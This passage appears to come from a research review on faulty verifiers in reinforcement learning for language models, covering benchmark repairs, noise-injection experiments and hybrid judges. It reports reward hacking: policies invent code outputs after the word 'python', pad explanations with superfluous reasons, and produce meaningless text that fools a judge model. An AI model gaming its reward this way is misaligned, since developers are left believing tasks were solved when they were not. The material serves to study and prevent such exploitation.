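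This sample is less selective than the first, because the filter covered every task. But the 445 tasks it didn't flag received no closer review, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

Both audits examined benchmarks, so neither measures how many faulty tasks a typical training set contains. Training sets built from the same kind of software history probably have similar faults, but their developers may filter tasks more or less strictly than benchmark developers do.

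### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. They count each task once in their results, under its main fault.

| Fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
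| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 repaired or removed tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. But over half of them had faults in the grading software or environment, which OpenAI didn't list among its main categories. Unstated requirements, contradictions and weak tests are closer to OpenAI's categories and affected 190 tasks, or 26%, so the two audits agree more closely when only these problems are compared.

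The repaired instructions had to state every behavior the tests check without revealing how the reference patch implements it. In one task, a program had to list the applications on a Mac. The tests expected the name "Sample", but the instructions led models to return "Sample.app", so engineers added a sentence saying that the program should remove ".app". A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then wrote a solution from the new instructions. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

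This check guards against a common mistake, where the person rewriting the instructions already knows the answer and so doesn't notice what is still missing. The results also show why deleting every task that models fail can be wasteful. Of 27 repaired instructions that Dan and colleagues examined, 18 belonged to tasks that every tested system had failed before the repair. Afterward, all the leading systems solved 15 of them.

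The paper also gives rare evidence on the accuracy of the filters. Two audits, both relying mainly on language models, flagged 200 tasks. Engineers rejected the flags on 45 of them, so deleting every flagged task would have removed many unnecessarily. Of the 119 tasks repaired because of an unstated requirement, the audits caught only 25, and a final review of the whole benchmark found the other 94.

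Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours deciding whether the flags were right, or about two hours per flagged task. The total labour was probably greater, because engineers had also revised many instructions in an earlier round. At the same rates, checking the flags for a training set of 10,000 software tasks would take about 5,500 hours, or roughly three years of one person's full-time work. This workload helps explain why teams with large training sets prefer to delete doubtful tasks.

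Most of the repairs addressed faults that cause false negatives. Engineers did not write new tests, so they removed nearly every task whose tests they found too weak. They found only 34 such tasks, or 4.7% of the benchmark. After the repair, Rajan's attacker still beat the tests in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that reviewers reading the tests notice far fewer weaknesses than an attacker can exploit. For the Beam team's terminal tasks, judge models review the tests, and then an agent with a list of known tricks tries to earn the reward without solving the task. The team delete every task on which the agent succeeds.

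## Training runs with known verifier errors

Repairing a verifier or its training problems takes time, so a developer needs to know which errors to remove first. Error counts aren't enough to decide this, because two equally common errors can affect a policy very differently. Several teams have therefore taken a verifier they trust, added errors of a known kind at a known rate, and trained policies on the resulting verdicts. They then used the original verifier, without the added errors, to measure what each policy had learned.

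Studies of training with known verifier errors appear to reach conflicting conclusions. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, by Plesner and colleagues, reports small losses when up to 30% of verdicts are wrong. Lv and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported that training tolerates 40% random errors. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reject the idea that training is robust to noise. Egashira and colleagues produced both harmless and ruinous errors on a single task. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tries to distinguish harmless errors from ruinous ones before training.

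The table lists the main results. Unless otherwise noted, each outcome is the difference in percentage points from the same model trained with correct rewards.

| Study | Model and task | Error | Rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, short Python problems | All verdicts for a problem inverted | 20% / 30% / 40% | −0.6 / −2.0 / −8.4 |
| Lv and colleagues | Maths problems | Rewards flipped at random | 40% | About −3, by Zhu and Kang's account |
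| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths problems | References taken from the model's own mistakes | 10% / 100% of problems | −1.5 / −8 to −10 |
| Zhu and Kang | Same | Random numbers as references | 100% of problems | 7 to 28 below the untrained model |
| Zhu and Kang | Five models (32B to 685B), database queries | Human mistakes in the references | 62% of problems | −6 to −12 |
| Egashira and colleagues | OLMo3-7B, decimal sums | Random false positives | 50% | −6.1 |
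| Egashira and colleagues | Same | Random false negatives | 50% | −13.5 |
| Egashira and colleagues | Same | Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | Always | −0.5 |
| Egashira and colleagues | Same | Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | Always | −39.2 |
| Egashira and colleagues | Same | Accepts any output containing "python" | Always | −91.5 |
| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | Qwen3-4B, explaining access decisions | Ignores superfluous reasons | Always | −21.8 |

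### Random flips

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 374 problems from MBPP, with a group of 16 rollouts per problem, and tested it on 90 others. The reward was the share of a problem's three tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, the training software selected each group with probability *p* and changed every pass to a failure and every failure to a pass in the selected groups.

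Inverting a group turns each reward *r* into 1 − *r*. The standard deviation stays the same and every advantage changes sign, so the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

The FPR and FNR both equal *p*, so the factor 1 − 2*p* is J. J is the exact factor for this kind of noise, even when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. At 20% noise, four groups push the policy in the right direction for every one that pushes it in the wrong direction.

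The average loss was no more than 2 points at any rate up to 30%, but the estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 50%, where J is zero, four runs averaged 0.355 late in training, below the untrained model's 0.487. Results varied widely among those four runs.

Inverting whole groups seems to be one of the mildest ways to get 10% of verdicts wrong. The paper also tried three finer kinds of noise at that rate, with these final scores:

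| What the software inverts | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All verdicts in 10% of groups | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| 10% of tests, for every rollout in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| 10% of rollouts, on every test | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| 10% of individual verdicts | 0.852 | 0.864 |

All four kinds of noise have a J of 0.8 and give a given program the same expected reward. They differ in how they affect rankings within a group. An error that affects only some rollouts can move a bad program above a good one, while noise that inverts whole groups either keeps a group's ranking or reverses it. The three finer settings had only one or two runs each, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Real errors probably fall between errors on individual rollouts and whole-group inversion, since Xin found that answer checkers' errors cluster strongly within groups without affecting every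 rollout.

Two features of the experiment helped the policy. The software drew new noise each time a problem came up, which with the paper's batch sizes was about 33 times per problem in 260 steps. At 20% noise, the chance that most of a problem's 33 groups are inverted is about 1 in 18,000, so the errors on each problem largely cancelled out. The software also gave −0.25 to any output without a code block, and the noise never altered this penalty. The untrained model often ran out of space before writing its program, so part of the improvement may come from learning to finish.

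According to Zhu and Kang, Lv and colleagues achieved a 67-point gain on MATH-500 despite randomly flipping 40% of rewards. Zhu and Kang object that practical verifiers usually follow fixed rules, so they repeat the same mistake whenever the same output appears.

### Wrong reference answers

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with wrong reference answers to study verifier errors that persist. They started from a dataset by Rulin Shao and colleagues, who had reported that training on entirely wrong references came within 5 points of training on correct ones. The wrong references were answers from the same model that a checker had rejected.

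In a sample of 20 of these answers, eight were correct but had been marked wrong, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form. These false negatives had put correct references into a dataset that was supposed to contain none. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with those lists using math-verify and a judge model, and removed 16.4% of the data. They then found no correct references in a sample of 100.

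After this cleaning, training on entirely wrong references lowered scores by 9.0 points on MATH-500 and by 8.5 to 10.0 points on two sets of competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. When allowed several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. As the share of wrong references rose from 10% to 100%, the drop grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

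Suppose the correct answer is 12, the reference is 15, and 30% of the policy's wrong answers are 15. The verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts 30% of the wrong ones, so J for this problem is −0.3. Whenever the problem comes up in training, the verifier rewards the same wrong answer, which the policy already produces often because the wrong reference came from the model itself. The average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong references than with the correct ones.

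Reference answers drawn at random from 1 to 1,000 did more harm, although the policy would rarely match them and J would be close to zero. The cause isn't clear, but the few matches may have had a large effect, since a lone accepted rollout in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +3.9.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of mistakes that people had made. They checked 600 training problems from BIRD, a dataset of problems that ask for database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five large models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original version than when trained on the corrected one. The test problems had been corrected separately, so errors in them are unlikely to explain the gap.

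### How much the two claims conflict

"Good enough" and "destructive" can both be true of the same training run because they involve different comparisons. Plesner and colleagues use "good enough" to mean that a policy can still improve a great deal with an imperfect verifier, as when Qwen3-8B rose from 0.487 to 0.883 with 10% noise. Zhu and Kang use "destructive" to mean that the policy ends up worse than it would have with clean data.

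The measured losses at 10% noise are also similar. Wrong references reduced the score by 1.5 points, which is between the 0.1 and 3.2 points that Qwen3-8B lost with the different kinds of flips. The disagreement is partly about whether a loss of this size matters.

At higher error rates, the type of error matters more than the percentage. When half the references are wrong, the other half still give correct rewards, but a verifier that inverts half of all groups has a J of zero on every problem, so its verdicts contain nothing useful. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, 50% wrong references lowered MATH-500 scores by a little over 3 points, while 50% flips lowered Qwen3-8B's score on its Python problems by more than 50 points.

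Training on the same problems repeatedly may explain why 40% random flips can do little harm in one experiment while wrong reference answers do lasting harm in another. When a problem comes up again, new random flips partly cancel earlier ones, but a wrong reference answer pushes the policy in the same direction each time. This is plausible, but neither paper tested both kinds of error on the same model and task. Egashira and colleagues did compare random errors with persistent ones.

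### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps and never repeated a problem. With correct rewards, success during training rose from about 20% to 90%. With errors, they saw three outcomes:

- **Delay.** The policy learns more slowly but approaches the same level.
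- **Plateau.** It improves, then stops well below that level.
- **Collapse.** It gets worse, sometimes until it solves almost nothing.

Random errors delayed learning, as *Rate or Fate?* predicts when J is positive, but the delay still lowers final accuracy if training ends early. After 500 steps, OLMo trained with 50% random false negatives solved 80.0% of test problems, compared with 93.5% when trained on correct rewards.

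Systematic false negatives also caused delays, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. But a policy can't avoid false negatives if the verifier rejects all answers to one type of problem, so it learns nothing from those problems.

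Systematic false positives were far more harmful. When the verifier accepted answers within 10% of the correct one, its FPR rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every rollout then earned the same reward, so the models had almost no signal to learn from. Accuracy on the test problems plateaued at 54.3% for OLMo and 69.2% for Qwen.

When the verifier accepted any output containing a chosen word, the effect depended on the word. With "Certainly", the models put the word before mostly correct reasoning and plateaued. With "python", they wrote code they couldn't run, invented its result, and finished with scores of 2.0% for OLMo and 0.6% for Qwen.

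To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. For the set *S* of outputs that contain trigger *t*, it is the average advantage those outputs would get from a faultless verifier:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A_i^*$$

The value is positive if outputs with the trigger are correct more often than others for the same problem. The team then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

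| Phrase that earns a reward | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Rewarding phrases associated with correct work tended to produce a plateau, whether or not the phrases were common at first. Phrases associated with wrong answers were harmless if they were rare at first, because the policy found correct answers before it learned to use the phrase. If they were common, the policy collapsed. When OLMo was rewarded for "reason step by", it repeatedly restated its instructions instead of solving the problem.

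A developer could estimate both quantities before training by relabelling a sample of outputs, but only for triggers they already suspect. The results also depend on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the error triggered by that word had no effect. But accepting near misses made this model collapse at most of the tolerances tested, whereas the two main models only plateaued.

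How often the verifier rewards the error also matters. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally. A wrong output that is always rewarded earns as much as a correct one and may be easier to produce, but at 50% it earns only half as much on average. A fault that appears only sometimes may therefore be less urgent to fix than one that appears every time.

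### Occasional checks with a trusted verifier

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether using the exact verifier for some training steps limits the damage. When they used it for one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. With the "python" error, using it for one step in ten only slowed the collapse, but using it for half the steps prevented it.

The trusted steps usually didn't remove the trigger. The policy learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the faulty verifier kept accepting every response, which gave the policy nothing to learn from. Nearly all the useful learning then came from the trusted steps. If using a trusted verdict for every second step is too expensive, the developer would do better to fix the error.

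### Predicting the damage before training

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tests whether an audit of the verifier alone can predict the outcome of training. The model is trained to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. A program can check all 124,416 possible requests and work out which features led to each decision. The true reward is high if the explanation cites those features and no others.

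Before training, the team wrote explanations of known quality and measured each degraded verifier's *selection error*. This is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half an error. A verifier that always ranks explanations correctly has a selection error of 0, and one that guesses has 0.5. If a verifier gives only 0 or 1 and its errors are independent, its selection error for one correct and one wrong output is

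$$\mathrm{FPR}\times\mathrm{FNR} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,\mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{FNR}\,(1-\mathrm{FPR})\big] = \frac{1-J}{2}$$

The verifier in the earlier table of 1,000 outputs has a J of 0.75, so its selection error would be 12.5%. Selection error extends J to rewards that can take any value.

The audit also records whether a verifier scores explanations too high on average (*optimistic*) or too low (*pessimistic*). The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each verifier. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. The table gives averages where there were two runs.

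| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.87 | Improved |
| Can't distinguish some related features | 0.03 | 0.83 | Improved |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.04 | 0.82 | Improved |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.14 | 0.66 | Got worse |
| Checks only for missing reasons | 0.13 | 0.69 | Added superfluous reasons |
| Checks only that the reasons are sufficient | 0.21 | 0.65 | Added superfluous reasons |
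| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.71 | Learned almost nothing |

Training with the two verifiers that ignore superfluous reasons led the policy to cite nearly everything. In one run with the sufficiency check, the verifier's average score rose to 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.667. The verifier that checks only the decision had the worst selection error but did less damage, because almost every rollout stated the right decision, so all the rewards in a group were equal in 137 of 150 steps.

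Selection error alone is therefore not enough, so the paper multiplies it by the share of steps in which the rewards in a group differ, which can be estimated from a short trial run. This product, combined with whether the verifier is optimistic, distinguished four outcomes: exploitation, lack of signal, dilution by noise, and little harm. The audit also correctly indicated that a language-model judge would be safe, although the judge's scores looked too generous at the start of training. The policy trained with this judge finished at 0.865, equal to the average with the exact verifier, but this was a single run.

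The team fitted the relation between the audit and the damage after the first set of runs had finished, so only the later replications could test whether the audit predicts the damage. The replications used different training software, two models and several numerical settings. The sufficiency check lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, clearly in seven. Optimistic verifiers again did more harm for a given value of the product.

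The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency check lowered the score by 0.218 in the first experiment but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in the replications, and the fitted slopes were three to four times smaller. Differences in the number of trained parameters, numerical precision and the amount of training didn't explain the gap. The starting model mattered in one case, where a version of Phi-3.5-mini with better initial training lost 0.087. A weaker version had lost almost nothing, perhaps because the weaker one wasn't capable enough to exploit the error. Developers can use the audit to decide which verifier to repair, but not yet to estimate how much loss the repair will prevent.

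### Precision or J

*Rate or Fate?* judges verifiers by J, which weights FPR and FNR equally. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* instead advises erring on the side of pessimism. For accept-or-reject verdicts, that usually means accepting fewer outputs, which favours precision over recall.

The evidence for this advice is mixed. Optimistic verifiers did more harm per unit of selection error, but only after weighting by the share of steps with a useful signal. Without the weighting, misreading 15% of features, a pessimistic error, did almost as much harm (0.21) as the optimistic sufficiency check (0.22).

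Two experiments with judge models in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* seem to support prioritising precision. Each judge predicted whether a program would pass its tests, and both had a recall above 90%. The policy trained with a larger judge peaked at 0.871, while the one trained with a smaller, less precise judge peaked at 0.704 and then declined. But precision also falls when a policy produces fewer correct programs, so the smaller judge's low precision may partly result from the poor policy. Plesner and colleagues caution that the comparison can't separate the two effects.

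They also trained with 25 combinations of FPR and FNR, but these runs are not a direct test because the software made each error for a whole group at once. A false-negative error set every reward in the group to 0 and a false-positive error set every reward to 1, so the advantages were zero in both cases. Swapping the two rates therefore makes almost no difference to the learning signal. Scores for swapped pairs still differed by up to 2.6 points, which gives an idea of how much single runs vary by chance.

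False positives and false negatives can be compared more fairly when errors affect each rollout separately. With 50% random errors of one kind, Egashira and colleagues found that OLMo lost 13.5 points from false negatives and 6.1 from false positives. Qwen lost slightly more from false positives (3.4 points) than from false negatives (1.5). *Rate or Fate?* also found false positives slightly worse at the same J. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* cites Mitsuhashi and colleagues' study of school maths problems, in which false negatives did more damage.

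The OLMo result fits the explanation given earlier for *Rate or Fate?*, that random false positives do more harm than random false negatives only on hard problems. When a policy is right 90% of the time, an FNR of 50% makes 45% of all verdicts wrong, while an FPR of 50% makes only 5% wrong. The small difference for Qwen doesn't fit this explanation.

For systematic errors, neither precision nor J reliably predicts training results. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer so that it accepted them on only one side. The new verifier had a lower FPR at the start of training and the same FNR, so its precision and J were both higher. Training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate every sum.

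The errors most worth removing are false positives that the policy already triggers fairly often and can trigger without solving the problem. Repeated errors in the reference answers are also worth fixing, because more training won't average them out. Random failures and avoidable false negatives can usually wait, unless they are very common or the training budget is small.

### Small models, short runs and Qwen

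Most of these experiments trained models with 1 to 9 billion parameters for 150 to 600 steps. A larger policy could find exploits that a small one can't, and performance that levels off in a short run could collapse in a longer one. In one of Egashira and colleagues' extra experiments, the policy's performance held steady until about step 200 and then began to decline.

Many of the results also come from Qwen models, and one of these models has improved in other experiments even when the rewards were unrelated to correctness. Tests on other families are less thorough. Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with whole-group flips, but its score fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 even with correct rewards, so the runs provide little evidence about the effect of noise.

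Some evidence comes from larger models. Egashira and colleagues saw the same three outcomes with OLMo3-32B, although they ran only 250 steps. Zhu and Kang's database experiment included models from three families besides Qwen and went up to 685 billion parameters. For those models, they trained small adapters instead of all the parameters and used only 600 problems.

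## Trials of hybrid verifiers and verifier ensembles

Combining verifiers can remove some errors without fixing the individual verifiers. The most common combination, the *hybrid verifier*, targets the false negatives of answer checkers. A rule checks each output first, a language model then reviews the outputs the rule rejected, and an output earns the reward if either accepts it.

Running the rule first saves computing, because the model checks only the outputs that the rule rejects. It can also improve accuracy, since a small model's reasoning sometimes leads it to reject a simple correct answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on answers to maths problems. The model accepted 77.4% of the correct answers on its own and 96.8% when combined with a rule.

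### How a second opinion changes the error rates

Suppose the model accepts a share *q* of the correct outputs that the rule rejected, and a share *a* of the wrong ones. The hybrid's error rates are then

$$\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{hybrid}} = \mathrm{FPR} + (1-\mathrm{FPR})\,a, \qquad \mathrm{FNR}_{\text{hybrid}} = (1-q)\,\mathrm{FNR}$$

where the rates on the right are the rule's. The model can only add acceptances, so the hybrid never has a higher FNR than the rule or a lower FPR. J changes by *q* × FNR − *a* × (1 − FPR).

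Take a rule that accepts no wrong outputs and rejects 10% of the correct ones, and a model that recovers 80% of those rejections.

| Verifier | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0% | 10% | 0.90 |
| With a model that accepts 5% of wrong outputs | 5% | 2% | 0.93 |
| With a model that accepts 15% of wrong outputs | 15% | 2% | 0.83 |

The hybrid has a higher J than the rule only if the model accepts less than 8% of wrong outputs. The limit is strict because the model can correct the rule's mistakes on only a tenth of the correct outputs, but it could mistakenly accept any of the wrong ones.

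Real models can miss this limit by a wide margin. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, where a rule had an FPR of 0% and an FNR of 10.4%, and a model verifier had an FPR of 33.6%. If these figures apply to the same outputs, a hybrid of the two would have a J of at most 0.66, compared with 0.90 for the rule alone, even if the model recovered every correct answer the rule rejected.

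A developer can check whether a hybrid raises J by auditing the outputs that the rule rejected but the model accepted. J rises if the share of correct outputs among these is higher than among all outputs. Suppose 500 of 1,000 outputs are correct, so the share to beat is 50%. Of the outputs the rule rejected, the first model in the table accepts 40 correct and 25 wrong ones, so 62% of its acceptances are correct and J rises. The second accepts 40 correct and 75 wrong ones, so only 35% are correct and J falls.

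A verifier with a higher J can still cause problems on hard questions. If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, the rule's verdicts have no effect on the policy. But if a model verifier accepts 5% of wrong outputs and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of the eight about 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). If it accepts only one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65.

### Four designs and their results

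Huang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, not trained for the job, to review the answers that math-verify rejected. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of the same size for this job. *xVerify* (2025) introduced a family of models trained to check answers, which other researchers have since used to provide rewards. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduced HERO, in which a model scores every output rather than reviewing only the rejections.

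The table compares each design with training on a rule alone. Gains are in percentage points on each study's own benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Design | Static accuracy | Gain in training | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 1.5B reviewer (Huang and colleagues) | Recall rises from 93.5% to 96.8% | 2.3 | 25.7% more training time |
| TinyV, 1.5B (Xu and colleagues) | FPR unreported | 2.6 and 2.8 | 6% more time per step |
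| xVerify (cited by Gupta and Joshi) | 89.1% in an independent test | 0.8 | Depends on the size of the model |
| HERO (Tao and colleagues) | J of 0.51 at best for the scoring model alone | 9.2 | A 7B model scores every rollout |

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o label 8,000 answers to problems from four maths datasets. Two people labelled a separate sample of 1,000 and agreed closely with GPT-4o. On answers from a strong model, three popular rule-based verifiers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average (the FNRs cited earlier) and had almost no false positives. On general science questions, the same verifiers rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers.

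The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B on one of the maths datasets, keeping the same rule but varying the reviewer that ran after it. The last column gives the average score on six benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint. The average before training was 41.0.

| Reviewer | Rejected correct answers recovered | Recall of the hybrid | Precision of the hybrid | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
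| None | 0% | 93.5% | 99.5% | 55.0 |
| Untrained 1.5B model | 50% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 57.3 |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 58% | 97.3% | 98.3% | 55.6 |
| general-verifier, a 1.5B model trained by another team | 80% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 57.0 |

The best reviewer in the static test recovered far more answers than the untrained one, but training with it did not produce a better policy. With general-verifier, the gain over the rule was 1.9 points on a second maths dataset and 3.6 points on science questions, where the rule makes many more mistakes. The 3.6-point gain is about seven of the science benchmark's 198 questions.

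**TinyV.** Xu and colleagues first checked how many of a widely used rule's rejections were mistaken. They had a 7B model answer more than 250,000 maths problems four times each, and collected about 226,000 boxed answers that the rule had rejected. Two language models then compared each answer with the reference. Both accepted 87,000 (38.5%), and a manual check of 200 found only one mistake. The true number of mistaken rejections may be higher, because the team counted an answer as correct only if both models accepted it.

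The paper's abstract gives this result as more than 38% of model-generated responses, but the figure is a percentage of the rejected answers only. The 7B model produced over a million responses, so false negatives were less than 9% of the total. The rule correctly accepted at most about 780,000 of the others, so its false negative rate was about 10% or higher.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned TinyV on 159,000 labelled answers, half of them correct. TinyV added much less training time than Huang and colleagues' reviewer, probably because it outputs only "True" or "False", while the reviewer writes out its reasoning. Xu and colleagues also built a version that reasons first, but found it too slow for training.

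The gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points, for two different policies, come from a test that favoured TinyV. Xu and colleagues trained on 5,000 problems chosen because the rule had already rejected correct answers to them, so TinyV had more to correct than it would in a typical training set.

In another comparison, they kept the rule but replaced these problems with 5,000 whose answers are easy to check. The average score was 2.6 points lower for one policy and 0.5 points lower for the other. Deleting problems that a rule handles badly, as many teams do, may therefore lower scores more than keeping them. The evidence is limited because the two sets came from different sources, and half the problems in the benchmark with the largest difference came from the same source as the harder set.

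**xVerify.** In its developers' tests, the smallest xVerify model, with 0.5 billion parameters, was more accurate than every other method except GPT-4o. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the family on answers to about 4,000 university-level and competition questions, labelled by human experts. A 9B version judged 89.1% of answers correctly overall and 96.5% in chemistry. Its accuracy in mathematics was only about 79%, assuming the four subjects count equally towards the overall figure.

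That comparison favours xVerify, because every verifier received xVerify's prompt and could reply with at most eight tokens, too few for models that reason before they answer. Li and colleagues conclude that specialised verifiers are the most accurate but miss correct answers in unusual forms, while general models accept more varied forms but have a greater risk of false positives.

**HERO.** Tao and colleagues use a *reward model*, a network that gives each output a score on a continuous scale. They first separate a group's rollouts by the rule's verdict. Within each set, they rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes *u* = 0 and the highest *u* = 1. The reward is

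$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the rule rejects} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta u & \text{if the rule accepts} \end{cases}$$

If α and β are both 0.1, rejected rollouts get rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.9 and 1.1. In a group that contains both kinds, a rollout's reward therefore depends mostly on whether the rule accepted it.

If the rule-based verifier rejects every answer in a group, only the reward model's scores determine the ranking, and GRPO magnifies small differences between them when it divides by the standard deviation. This helps if the verifier rejected a correct answer that the reward model scores highly, but if all the answers are wrong, training reinforces whichever one the reward model prefers.

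On 750 answers to problems chosen because they are hard to check, the reward model's FPR ranged from 18% to 46%, depending on the acceptance threshold. Its J was never above 0.51, while the best rule had a J of 0.68. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which the same reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers. The wrong answers in that study were corrupted versions of correct ones, which may have made them easier to spot.

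HERO still had the largest gain in training. On test problems with hard-to-check answers, the policy trained with HERO scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for training with the rule alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. But HERO also ranks the answers that the rule accepts and creates a training signal in groups where the rule gives every answer the same verdict, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from correcting false negatives.

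### Why better accuracy gave small gains in training

Reviewers' gains look largest when measured only on outputs that the rule rejected, but few correct outputs are in that group. In Huang and colleagues' static test, the rule already accepted 93.5% of correct answers. Replacing the untrained reviewer with general-verifier raised the share of the remaining correct answers that were recovered from 50% to 80%, but lowered the hybrid's FNR only from 3.2% to 1.3%. A change that small should barely affect the learning signal.

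The difference was probably smaller still during training. The static test used answers from a strong 32B model, and rules make fewer mistakes on answers from weaker models, such as the 7B policy being trained. The policy may also have learned to avoid some of the rule's false negatives without a reviewer, as Egashira and colleagues' policies did.

False negatives also tend to delay learning more than they limit it. In an analysis by Xu and colleagues, the rule marked every rollout wrong for 50% of problems early in training, while the language models that relabelled the rollouts did so for 35%. A reviewer would therefore have made more groups useful at that stage. The gap narrowed later, as the policy solved more problems with answers in a form the rule accepted.

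Most of TinyV's average gain came from one benchmark of hard-to-check answers, where the two policies gained 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the other three benchmarks, they averaged gains of 0.2 and 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues graded those three with the same rule that TinyV was meant to correct, so the scores would not reflect any improvement on answers that the rule can't recognise.

Accuracy still matters when it is low. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Above that level, a static test is a poor guide to how a judge will perform in training, partly because it doesn't show what the policy will learn to exploit.

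### A judge that the policy learned to exploit

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a reviewer model on about 20,000 of its own judgments that matched GPT-4o's. On average across four datasets, the reviewer then recovered 62% of wrongly rejected answers, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and 73% of its acceptances were correct, up from 68%.

They then used the hybrid verifier in training. To estimate the true reward, they had GPT-4o regrade answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. The two rewards stayed close for about 450 steps. Then the hybrid's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell steeply, and the policy's benchmark scores collapsed.

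Even the best checkpoint was barely better than training with the rule alone. On the second maths dataset, it was 3.2 points worse. On science questions, the policy scored 35.9%, down from 36.4% before training.

Some judges accept meaningless text, and this policy had learned to produce it. The static test contained only genuine attempts at the problems, so it couldn't reveal this weakness. The policy could earn the reward every time without solving anything, as with the "python" error that Egashira and colleagues planted.

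Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in the untrained reviewer when they tested it on deliberately worthless answers, but the policy never exploited it. They suspect the policy was too weak to discover it. A training run without exploitation is therefore not good evidence that the same reviewer is safe for a stronger policy.

Several defences have some support:

- **Use a judge that gives only a verdict.** An answer can steer a judge's written reasoning, but a verdict-only judge doesn't write any. In six categories of worthless answers, the two xVerify models that Huang and colleagues tested accepted at most 1.1%, while general-verifier accepted up to 28.5%. With the 3B xVerify model as the reviewer, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Both verdict-only judges came from one family with its own training data, so their format may not be the only reason.
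- **Train the judge on its own false positives.** Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that did this and reduced the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42. It prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused. A fresh search still found text that the improved judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.
- **Limit when the judge can give a reward.** Gupta and Joshi also describe a design that consults a model only if the rule rejects every rollout in the group. This avoided the exploitation that occurred when the model supplied the whole reward. An exploit then earns nothing on any problem for which the rule accepts at least one rollout.

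A larger judge does not reliably reject worthless answers. Among the 72-billion-parameter judges that Huang and colleagues tested, a general model accepted 1.2% of the worthless answers on average, but a model specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0%.

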